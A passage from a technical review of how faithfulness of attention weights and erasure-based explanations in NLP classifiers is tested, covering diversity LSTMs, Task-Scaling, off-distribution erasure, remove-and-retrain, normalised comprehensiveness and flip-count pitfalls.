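Mohankumar and colleagues tried to change the model so that its attention weights would matter. They blamed the LSTM's hidden states (the vectors the encoder produces), which tend to point in similar directions. If the states are similar, then very different weights give nearly the same average, and the prediction hardly changes. They measured the similarity by what they call conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all n states:

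conicity = (1/n) × Σ cosine(h_i, mean of all h)

Conicity is 1 when all the states point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 over 14 tasks. On IMDB it was 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° between a typical state and the mean. Mohankumar and colleagues report only 0.08 for random vectors on that dataset. If n states of equal length are all at right angles to one another, their conicity is 1/√n, or about 0.07 for an average IMDB review.

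Two modified LSTMs reduced conicity. The orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds a penalty for conicity to its training objective, which lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. With this penalty, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5% on IMDB and from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN articles.

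In several datasets, the attention ranking then flipped decisions after far fewer removals, and shuffling the weights changed the output much more. Attention also agreed better with gradients in most tasks. On Yelp reviews, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79, while the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. On natural language inference, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. (Annotators preferred the new heat maps in all four datasets they were shown, but that is evidence of plausibility.)

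The flip test compares attention only with a random order. It doesn't include a gradient ranking, which needed fewer removals than attention in Serrano and Smith's study and might still do so in the new models. The earlier flips also come from different networks, and flip counts may not be comparable across networks. The experiment supports the diagnosis, because the weights mattered more once the vectors differed, but it doesn't make heat maps from ordinarily trained LSTMs more reliable.

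Question answering and paraphrase detection didn't fit the pattern. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM's decisions already flipped after few removals, because it attended to the answer word and couldn't answer without that vector. In paraphrase detection, decisions still flipped only after many removals, even in the new models. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to the task requiring a careful reading of the whole sentence.

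### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and put some uncontextualised information back. Their method, Task-Scaling or TaSc, learns a score s for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The attention layer then outputs

Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

instead of Σ_i α_i h_i. In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's original vector by it, and adds up the elements to get s.

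The table gives results without and with Lin-TaSc, averaged over the five encoders and both forms of attention. ADR is a set of tweets that may mention adverse drug reactions, and MIMIC is the anaemia task.

| Dataset | Flip fraction, attention | Flip fraction, gradient × attention | Top-token flip rate, attention | Top-token flip rate, gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.23 | 16.7% → 12.5% | 24.1% → 29.4% |
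| ADR tweets | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.34 | 4.5% → 5.8% | 6.0% → 10.3% |
| IMDB | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 6.6% → 5.0% | 10.3% → 12.0% |
| AG News | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 3.5% → 3.1% | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| MIMIC | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 3.0% → 2.5% | 4.3% → 6.2% |

The product of gradient and attention showed the largest improvement, from 0.77 to 0.34 on ADR. In the long MIMIC records, it needed about 44 deletions instead of 220. Plain attention improved only slightly on four datasets and got worse on the fifth. Its top token flipped fewer decisions than before on every dataset except ADR.

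This may be because Task-Scaling multiplies each vector by α_i s_i, so a ranking by α_i alone ignores s_i, including its sign, which can be negative. The gradient with respect to α_i and the product both take s_i into account. With Task-Scaling, attention weights may describe the layer less completely than before, even though the model became easier to explain in other ways.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the product in models with Lin-TaSc against three methods that don't use attention (word omission, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one). The product needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 comparisons. But the other three methods were applied to models without Task-Scaling, and their flip fractions mostly fell when they were applied to models with it. Some of the product's advantage therefore came from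 the models rather than the explanations.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats attention as one ingredient of an explanation. *Reading Why* (2026) compares several rankings on 1,000 test pairs by deleting each ranking's top word and recording how often the decision flips. For a model with ordinary softmax attention, gradient times attention was the best ranking apart from trying every deletion. Its flip rate was 3.5 percentage points below that of the paper's proposed new architecture, with an uncertainty interval of 0.1 to 7 points. The rate for integrated gradients was 12 points below the new architecture's. Gradient times attention also did well in Serrano and Smith's tests, although the calculation here is somewhat different because it combines attention from many parts of a transformer.

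*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) reports a similar problem with learned gates, which control how much of each part of an image a vision model uses. The gate ranked evidence better than a version of layer-wise relevance propagation in only 3 of 15 runs. According to the paper, its deletion score, which uses the change in the model's raw output, may favour gradient-based methods.

Removal is still the usual check on newer attention-based methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), for example, tests its scores for language models by blocking attention to tokens in order of influence, starting with the most influential in one test and the least influential in another.

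*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from the earlier dispute that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance. The flip counts support that conclusion, but the review overstates Serrano and Smith's results when it says they showed that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". In their tests, the most-attended item usually mattered more than a random one, and they called attention a noisy predictor of importance. A person who can read a model's attention weights can usually also compute the gradients with one backward pass through the network, so there is rarely a practical reason to rank items by the weights alone.

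## Does erasure test the model on inputs it never learned to handle?

Usually, it does. A classifier trained on whole reviews has not seen a review with half its words deleted, or one with a vector of zeros in place of "wooden". Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the training data. If the decision flips after an erasure, the missing words may have been the evidence for the original decision. But the flip may also be a reaction to the unusual input, in which case the test provides little evidence about the words' importance.

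*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. When a random 90% of each photograph's pixels were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

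Comparing a ranking with random removals helps, because both texts then lose the same number of words. It doesn't solve the problem, because which words are removed also matters. Removing verbs may leave odder sentences than removing adjectives, so a ranking that puts verbs first may flip more decisions for that reason.

### Whose behaviour does the score reflect?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out a weakness in this objection. For a given trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change, because that is how the model responds to the replacement. Asking what it would have done if it had learned to handle such inputs is asking about a different model.

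Hase and colleagues think another form of the objection still holds. People take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a score based on unfamiliar inputs partly reflects chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights. They call these scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores convey something other than what people expect.

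Their example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The experimenter erases a word by replacing it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Every erased input is then the same symbol, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. Erasing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.08 in the first classifier and 0.78 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

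A vector of zeros has the same problem, because the classifier still assigns it a class even though it looks blank to a person. Suppose each word vector is a single number, from 1 for the harshest words to 3 for the warmest, and a classifier averages them and calls a review positive if the average is above 2. A review of three words with values of 2.5 is positive. Replacing one of them with 0 lowers the average to 1.67 and flips the decision, because 0 is below the value of even the harshest real word. The review stays positive if the word is instead replaced with the neutral value 2, which gives an average of 2.33, or deleted, which leaves the average at 2.5.

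In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) tested models on text with every token masked. The only information left is the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) did worse.

### What each replacement removes and adds

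| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The word and its place in the text | A shorter text, often with broken grammar |
| Zero vector | The word, but not its place | An artificial vector that may count as evidence |
| Mask token | The word, but not its place | A symbol whose meaning the model may have lost in fine-tuning |
| Average vector | Whatever sets the word apart from the average word | A vector that may match no real word |
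| Value sampled from other inputs | The word | A real word that may not fit, or may favour a class |
| Text from a language model | Only what the context doesn't already imply | Fluent text that may restore the word or bring new evidence |

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa have seen mask tokens before, because they are first trained to guess hidden words. But that training usually hides only about 12% to 15% of the tokens, while an erasure test may hide all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses no masks, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expect models to forget how to handle them.

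An average vector is neutral in a linear model because it contributes exactly what an average word would. In a network with several layers, though, the output for the average vector may not equal the average output for real words.

Sampling avoids artificial vectors but can replace "dull" with "superb", so the experimenter has to average over many draws. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of this average. The marginal version draws replacements regardless of the remaining words, and the conditional version draws only replacements that fit them. The two agree when the features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

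Replacing a word with a language model's suggestions approximates the conditional version. The text stays fluent, but predictable words are nearly impossible to erase because the model suggests them again. In *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when it was masked in "hot air balloons", and gave "stepping" 0.979 in "a good stepping stone". Averaging over BERT's suggestions for "stepping" can therefore lower the classifier's probability by at most about 0.02, even if the decision depends entirely on that word. Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero each time.

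Hase and colleagues compared five replacements by erasing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the erased tokens. With BERT on film-review sentences, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same task, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

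They take a larger drop as a sign that the input is more unusual. This is reasonable for zeros and masks, because both remove the same words and put nothing readable in their place. It is less convincing for the language model, because its replacement words can cause errors even in a classifier that handles fluent text well.

The objection applies less to Serrano and Smith's test than to zeroing words in the input. They renormalise the attention weights, so the classification layer still receives a weighted average of real vectors until the last item is removed. But an average over three vectors may be unlike the averages over hundreds that it received in training.

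### When the replacement decides the winner

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring each word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions, and reported that this worked better than replacing it with zeros or an "unknown word" token. Their test also used BERT to replace the top-ranked words. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with two tests, one that fills the gaps with BERT's top suggestion and one that deletes the words. Both tests remove up to 20% of a text and measure the area under the classifier's probability curve, where lower is better.

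| How the explanation removes a word | Film reviews, test deletes | Film reviews, test uses BERT | Inference, test deletes | Inference, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's suggestions | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Zero vector | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

On film reviews, the explanation that deletes words ranks best when the test also deletes them, but worst when the test replaces them with BERT's suggestions. The explanation that uses BERT's suggestions moves from worst to best on both film reviews and natural language inference. Under the BERT test, the gaps are small for film reviews and much larger for natural language inference. Each test favours the explanation that removes words the way the test does, and Pham and colleagues warn that comprehensiveness and sufficiency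 share this bias in principle.

For a less biased test, they also removed the top-ranked words from the training texts and trained new classifiers. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.59% for the deletion ranking and 76.22% for BERT's suggestions. The lower accuracy favors deletion, and the difference is small but statistically significant. The other comparisons showed no significant difference. More natural text did help when they used it in LIME, which removes many words at once, so the benefit may depend on how much of the text is removed.

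Researchers can also check an explanation without removing anything. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, joined fragments of documents from different classes. If a classifier labels the result as politics, the top-ranked word should come from a fragment of a politics document. The mixture is unusual too, but each fragment is real text. However, the test assumes the model found its evidence where the labels suggest it should be.

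### Confidence in meaningless fragments

Strange inputs can prevent flips as well as cause them. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important words from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They estimated importance from gradients and used a beam search to find the shortest fragments. They shortened questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and the second sentence of natural language inference pairs. On average, 2.3 words remained in each kind of question and 1.5 in the inference sentences.

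The model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly, and it gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. In an inference example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the model judged that a second sentence about two men dancing contradicted it. When only the word "dancing" remained of the second sentence, the model still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71, although the first sentence plainly supports that word.

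People could not do the same. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. On inference pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. It fell less for contradictions (76% to 61%) and barely changed for neutral pairs (55% to 53%). People also showed no consistent preference between these fragments and ones made by removing words at random.

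Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards confidence on complete inputs but never penalises it on fragments. This distorts erasure scores predictably. By the usual formula, the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 for keeping the entire question. Flip counts are distorted too, because a model that stays confident on the remaining words will flip late even if the ranking put the right words first.

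Some of this is information about the model, not a fault of the test. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word "Broncos" had the lowest importance, and removing it left the model's confidence at about 0.9. Yet without that word the question has no clear answer, because the passage the model reads names the practice grounds of two teams. Feng and colleagues consider the low score correct, since the model had made little use of the team's name.

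The experiment doesn't show that most fragments behave like this, because the search was for fragments that preserve the prediction. The model also still had the full paragraph, image or first sentence, and may have based its answer largely on that.

To reduce the problem, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The shortest fragments grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for questions about paragraphs, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for inference and from 2.3 to 2.9 for questions about images.

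### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues propose to make the damage familiar. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the result for pixels removed at random.

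Removing the features that a good ranking places highest should lower accuracy more than removing features at random. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better. These experiments required training well over a thousand networks, because each ranking needed five new networks at every level of removal on each of three image datasets.

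The bigger drawback is that ROAR evaluates networks that didn't exist when the explanations were made. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that, if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. But the original model may have depended on the removed inputs even if accuracy stays high.

A small example shows how. Suppose a model has to recover a signal z from three measurements that share the same noise η:

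x₁ = 2z + η, x₂ = z + η, x₃ = η

The model computes x₁ − x₃ = 2z. The measurement x₃ contains no signal, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. Setting x₃ to zero leaves 2z + η, so an erasure test detects that the model depends on it. ROAR removes x₃ and trains a new model, which computes x₁ − x₂ = z and does just as well, so x₃ looks unimportant. Both results are correct, because erasure tests whether the original model uses x₃, while ROAR tests whether the remaining data is enough for a new model to do as well.

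Hooker and colleagues' demonstration has this structure. They generated 16 features with shared noise, only four of which contained signal. When they removed the other 12 first, without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, and they count this as an error of the ordinary test. But they used a least-squares model, whose formula generally gives those 12 features nonzero weights because they help cancel the noise, so the original model did depend on them.

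Removal can also leave clues about the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues describe the equivalent for text. If a ranking removes "bad" from negative reviews because it supports the negative label, the word remains only in positive reviews, and a new classifier can learn that "bad" means positive. In one of their tasks, accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. They argue that such clues can make an explanation look worse than it is, but not better.

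Recursive ROAR is mainly meant to handle redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier still gets the answer right even if the ranking was faithful. Recursive ROAR masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains, computes a new ranking with the retrained model, and repeats. After "great" is masked, "liked" moves to the top of the ranking and is masked next. Like other tests that recompute the ranking, though, it doesn't test the one heat map that a user sees.

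The table gives some of their results for LSTM classifiers. A score of 0 means no better than random masking, and 100 means that accuracy falls at once to its level with everything masked.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Natural language inference | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
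| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |

Attention scored higher than the plain gradient on all eight datasets, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. Serrano and Smith mostly found the opposite with flip counts. This may be partly because the gradient here was unsigned and taken with respect to the input words, whereas theirs was signed and taken with respect to the attention weights. Recursive ROAR also tests something different, namely whether new classifiers do worse without the masked words. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found that the words an LSTM gives high attention weights are useful to another model. The new result strengthens that finding but doesn't show which vectors a particular LSTM relied on.

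No method in the table performs best on every model and task. Integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the LSTM on inference but scored 56.7 for RoBERTa on the same task. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure faithfulness again for each model and task.

### Training the model on erasures from the start

Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to the model's training data, with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens erased and the label unchanged. They use the resulting model for both the task and the erasure test. After this training, accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with random erasures rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the erased tokens no longer made much difference.

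The new training also changed the scores of explanations. On the inference task, Hase and colleagues looked for good explanations by trying random sets of words and keeping the best. With ordinary training, this produced a sufficiency of −1.5 points, which means the model was more confident on the chosen fragments than on the full text, much as Feng and colleagues had found. With the new training, sufficiency was 15.4 points, so the fragments no longer seemed to be enough for the model. The ranking of the methods changed as well. Anchors, which searches for a few words that nearly guarantee the decision, scored better than LIME on the ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but worse on the new ones (31.0 against 27.1).

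Madsen, Reddy and Chandar hide anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. Over 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, although training took about twice as long and sometimes failed on two artificial tasks. They also checked whether masks chosen by an explanation, which are not random, still counted as familiar. A statistical test compared the model's internal vectors for these texts with its vectors for randomly masked ones. It consistently found no sign of unfamiliar inputs only for the models trained with masks, apart from a few completely masked datasets. (Such a test can fail to find a difference, but it can't prove that there is none.)

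Explanations that use masking did best on these models. On film-review sentences, the area between the accuracy curves for random and ranked masking was 51.6 for leave-one-out scores and 12.2 for gradients. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar believe that their training makes explanations more faithful, but they have no direct comparison with ordinary models, because they consider the test invalid on those models and didn't run it.

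Training on randomly masked texts produces a new model, so the explanation applies to that model and not the original. This is no obstacle for someone who is still choosing what to deploy, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a system already in use. The training also changes what an erasure means. Ideally, the model learns the probability of each class given the visible words. If those words already imply "hot", masking that word will change little, just as when a language model fills the gap. In this case, however, the low score correctly describes how the model behaves.

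### Making familiarity a condition

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B, turns this approach into a definition. An explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance (agreement) and the intervention produces a state that the model was trained on or explicitly prepared for (validity). By this standard, replacing a word with zeros in an ordinary model is not a valid test, whatever the result.

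Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for masked words because its main training task is to restore hidden tokens, with anywhere from none to all of them hidden. Its developer, Guide Labs, reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Leave-one-out scores can fail to predict the effect of erasing several words, even when the model has learned to handle erased inputs. Suppose the either-word classifier was trained on masked reviews and handles every gap correctly. Its scores for "dull" and "wooden" would both still be 0, wrongly suggesting that masking both words changes nothing.

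Most language models in use learn by predicting the next token of intact text, so few erasures would pass the validity test for them. Zeroing keys and values, as Jiang and colleagues do, is one that would not. This makes it more important to state the replacement, as Sarpong and Commey advise. An experimenter can also repeat the test with a different replacement, as Jiang and colleagues did with deletion and zeroing. If the results agree, they are less likely to be an artefact of one replacement, though both erasures may still be unfamiliar to the model.

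## Does a quick flip mean a good explanation?

A quick flip is some evidence for the ranking, since removing the top-ranked items was enough to change the decision, but it doesn't by itself show that the explanation is good. The number of removals also depends on the decision. Some decisions change quickly under almost any ranking, while others take many removals even under a perfect one.

### Confident decisions flip later

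For example, a classifier might add up a score for each word in two 20-word reviews, with every supporting word adding 1 to the margin. The margin is 0.5 for the first review and 3.5 for the second. If words are erased in the order of a perfect ranking, the supporting words go first, so the first decision flips after one removal and the second after four. The flip fractions are 0.05 and 0.20, but the second explanation is no worse than the first.

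Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, measured this dependence in a small neural network that classifies film reviews. The rank correlation between the network's confidence and the flip fraction was 0.58 when words were removed in random order, 0.81 for both the leave-one-out and gradient rankings, and 0.93 for a rough version of LIME that used only 500 altered copies of each text. With correlations this high, someone could roughly predict from the network's confidence alone which reviews would flip late.

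How soon the decision flips depends on the task too. Nguyen also tested logistic regression, a linear model whose weights directly give the correct word ranking. Removing words in that order flipped the model's decision after an average of 4.5% of the words in film reviews, but 16.0% in posts from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. This is probably because one word such as "terrific" can decide how a film review is classified, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more words.

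The best reply is that different rankings of the same text are tested on the same decision by the same model, so the model's initial confidence is the same for each. If removing items in gradient order flips the decision after five removals and removing them in attention order flips it after twelve, confidence can't explain the difference. Serrano and Smith's case against attention relies on comparisons of this kind, so the objection doesn't refute it.

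Comparisons between models lack this protection, because even a random order flips fragile decisions early, as it did in the models without encoders. Serrano and Smith suspect that the effect was strongest on Amazon reviews because a model without an encoder has to store everything it learns about the decision in its word vectors. Amazon has more than twice as many documents per distinct word vector as any of their other datasets.

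### Putting models on the same scale

Two models can also differ in how many features they use and how they combine them. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with four toy models. Each takes four yes/no features and outputs 1 when all four are present. The table gives the highest comprehensiveness, averaged over the four removals, that any ranking can reach. The last column adds to the paper's example the rule that the decision flips when the output drops below 0.5.

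| How the model uses its four features | Best possible comprehensiveness | Fewest removals to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them, with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Adds them, with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.7 if either of the first two is present, plus 0.3 if either of the others is | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.7 if both of the first two are present, plus 0.3 if both of the others are | 0.925 | 1 |

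Every score in the table comes from a perfect ranking, but anyone who compared these models by their scores would conclude that some had better explanations than others.

The best attainable score varies just as much between real models. For Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues tried removing the words in every possible order. The highest comprehensiveness they could reach was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

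Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking of the same text could get from the same model:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, so they estimate the two limits with a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. Keeping five candidates at a time was enough on most datasets, but AG News articles needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in these articles matter only in combination, which a narrow search would miss.

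Normalising changed the order of the models much more than the order of the explanation methods. Kendall's τ between the original and normalised rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. For models, it ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, depending on the dataset and score. The order of the methods was stable mostly because of how the formula works. Rescaling can't change which method scores higher for a given text and model, so methods can change places only when the scores are averaged over texts.

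Normalisation only partly solves the problem. If a text's lowest and highest possible scores are close together, dividing by the small gap turns a trivial difference into a large one. The rescaled scores also differ between models. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues guess that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as words acting independently, don't hold for RoBERTa.

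They didn't normalise flip counts, but they suspect these have the same flaw, because a model that relies on fewer features changes its decision after fewer removals. The last column of the table supports this suspicion.

If a retrained model's decisions flip sooner, that alone doesn't show that its explanations are better. Chrysostomou and Aletras reported earlier flips with Task-Scaling, and Mohankumar and colleagues reported them with their modified LSTMs. The new models may have better explanations, but they may also be less confident or rely on fewer words. With Task-Scaling, even rankings that ignore attention mostly flipped decisions sooner, as they would if the decisions had become easier to flip. Testing the old and new models with words removed in random order would help to tell these cases apart. If random removal also flips decisions sooner, and by as much as the explanation's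 ranking does, the earlier flips are not evidence of a better explanation.

A model that relies on fewer words may still be worth having. Edin and colleagues agree, but they want researchers to measure that property directly, by how evenly importance is spread over the features, rather than include it in the faithfulness score. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on training with erased texts.

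### Searching for the best score

If a good erasure score made an explanation good, researchers could search directly for the ranking with the best score instead of inventing explanation methods. Zhou and Shah ask why they don't. The search is fast enough, at least for short texts. Their beam search took 4.4 seconds per film-review sentence, while LIME took 4.8. A version that kept only one candidate at a time took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

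A more serious worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The ranking found by search might exploit the score's formula or quirks of the model, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence.

To check for the first problem, Zhou and Shah scored the searched rankings on measures the search hadn't optimised. The average flip fraction was 0.25, better than LIME's 0.28 and far better than the 0.72 of a random order. This is only mildly reassuring, because comprehensiveness and flip fraction are calculated from the same sequence of deletions.

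For the second problem, they added random noise to the ranks so that words changed places. If the ranking's advantage depended on lucky fragments, it should then have disappeared. The ranking's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but it still had the best comprehensiveness and flip fraction when the noise had a standard deviation of four places in sentences averaging 19 words.

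Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any score defines an explanation, the one that scores best, and any explanation method defines a score, such as closeness to its own output. Every method can therefore come first in some test.

Whether this makes the flip count circular depends on the claim. If someone only wants to know the smallest set of words whose erasure would change the decision, the minimal flipping set is the answer by definition. A search for it needs no further proof of faithfulness, though its result still depends on how the words are erased. If the claim is that a ranking describes how the model reached its decision, a low count is weaker evidence when the method could run the test in advance. An explanation method needs only the model and the text to calculate its own score and improve it, while a classifier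 can't do this in an accuracy test because it never sees the correct labels.

None of this helps the case for attention weights, which are computed without running the test in advance. If the weights were never meant to identify a minimal set of items whose removal changes the decision, as their defenders could argue, then a heat map of them shouldn't be presented as a short list of reasons for that decision.

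### Large changes without a flip

A flip count doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the top class in place. It also can't show whether a ranking correctly identifies the words that oppose the decision, because erasing those words normally raises the probability of the top class.

Graded scores can check whether a method finds evidence against a prediction. Nguyen deleted the ten words that each method ranked as the strongest evidence against the neural network's prediction. For film reviews, deleting words by the leave-one-out ranking raised the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.074 over the ten deletions, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.007. Flip counts would have missed the rise, because making the predicted class more probable doesn't change the decision.

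The two kinds of score can also rank methods differently. On the newsgroup posts, leave-one-out lowered the neural network's probability slightly more than LIME with 5,000 samples (0.142 against 0.139), but LIME flipped the decision slightly sooner (after removing 25.9% of words against 26.6%). The difference in flip fraction wasn't statistically significant. The rankings may differ because the graded score stopped after ten words, while most flips presumably came later.

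The flip count is useful because the decision is often what matters to the person it affects. An applicant whose loan is refused gains nothing if the probability of refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.51. The count also needs only the model's label, so it works on systems that don't reveal their probabilities. When the probabilities are available, there is little reason not to report the change in probability as well.

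### Texts that never flip

The texts left out because their decision never flips are not a random sample. In Serrano and Smith's procedure, they can only be texts that the model assigned to its default class, because all others flip by the time the last item is removed.

Suppose a two-class sentiment model's default class is "positive". The excluded reviews are then all ones the model called positive. The remaining positive reviews are those with enough negative evidence to flip the decision partway through. The average flip fraction therefore mostly describes explanations of negative and mixed reviews rather than enthusiastic ones.

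Excluding texts that never flip matters less for comparing rankings on one model. If no ranking can flip a text, leaving it out can't change which ranking has the lower average. But it can reverse a comparison between models. If 10% of texts never flip in one model and the rest have an average flip fraction of 0.40, while 40% never flip in a second model and the rest average 0.30, excluding the texts that never flip makes the second model look better. Giving them a score of 1, as Zhou and Shah do, changes the averages to 0.46 and 0.58, and the first model looks better. Reporting the share of excluded texts for each predicted class would reveal the problem.

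### Flips in an untrained network

Some flips may come from a network's architecture rather than from anything it has learned. A simple check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the test. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018 for explanations of image classifiers.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, applied an erasure test to neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. At each step, the network chooses which customer to visit next, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi ranked the locations by gradient and altered the data of the top-ranked one, which changed the network's choice in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on its design. Altering the top five locations raised this only to between 47% and 56%.

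The table compares the trained networks with copies that have random weights. The last two columns show how much the log-probability of the original choice fell.

| Encoder | Flips, trained | Flips, random weights | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with specialised subnetworks | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

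The attention network flips only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, and Afifi concludes that part of what its explanations highlight comes from the architecture. That may be right, but many of the random network's flips were probably near-ties, in which a tiny change was enough to put another customer ahead. Altering the top location flipped its choice 27% of the time, even though the log-probability of the original choice barely changed. The confidence problem therefore applies here too, and an untrained network's flip rate can exaggerate the role of architecture.

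The study gives no flip rate for a randomly chosen location, so it's hard to say whether 47% is high. The rate would also be unsurprising if the top-ranked location was often the customer the network was about to visit.

In the same study, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had average flip rates within 2 percentage points of one another. But for the attention network, plain gradients attributed about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put the most weight on time windows. The flip test altered whole locations, including their demand and time windows, so it couldn't show which explanation was right. A dispatcher who wants to know why a van is skipping a customer needs to know which of these factors drove the decision.

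### Do quick flips help people?

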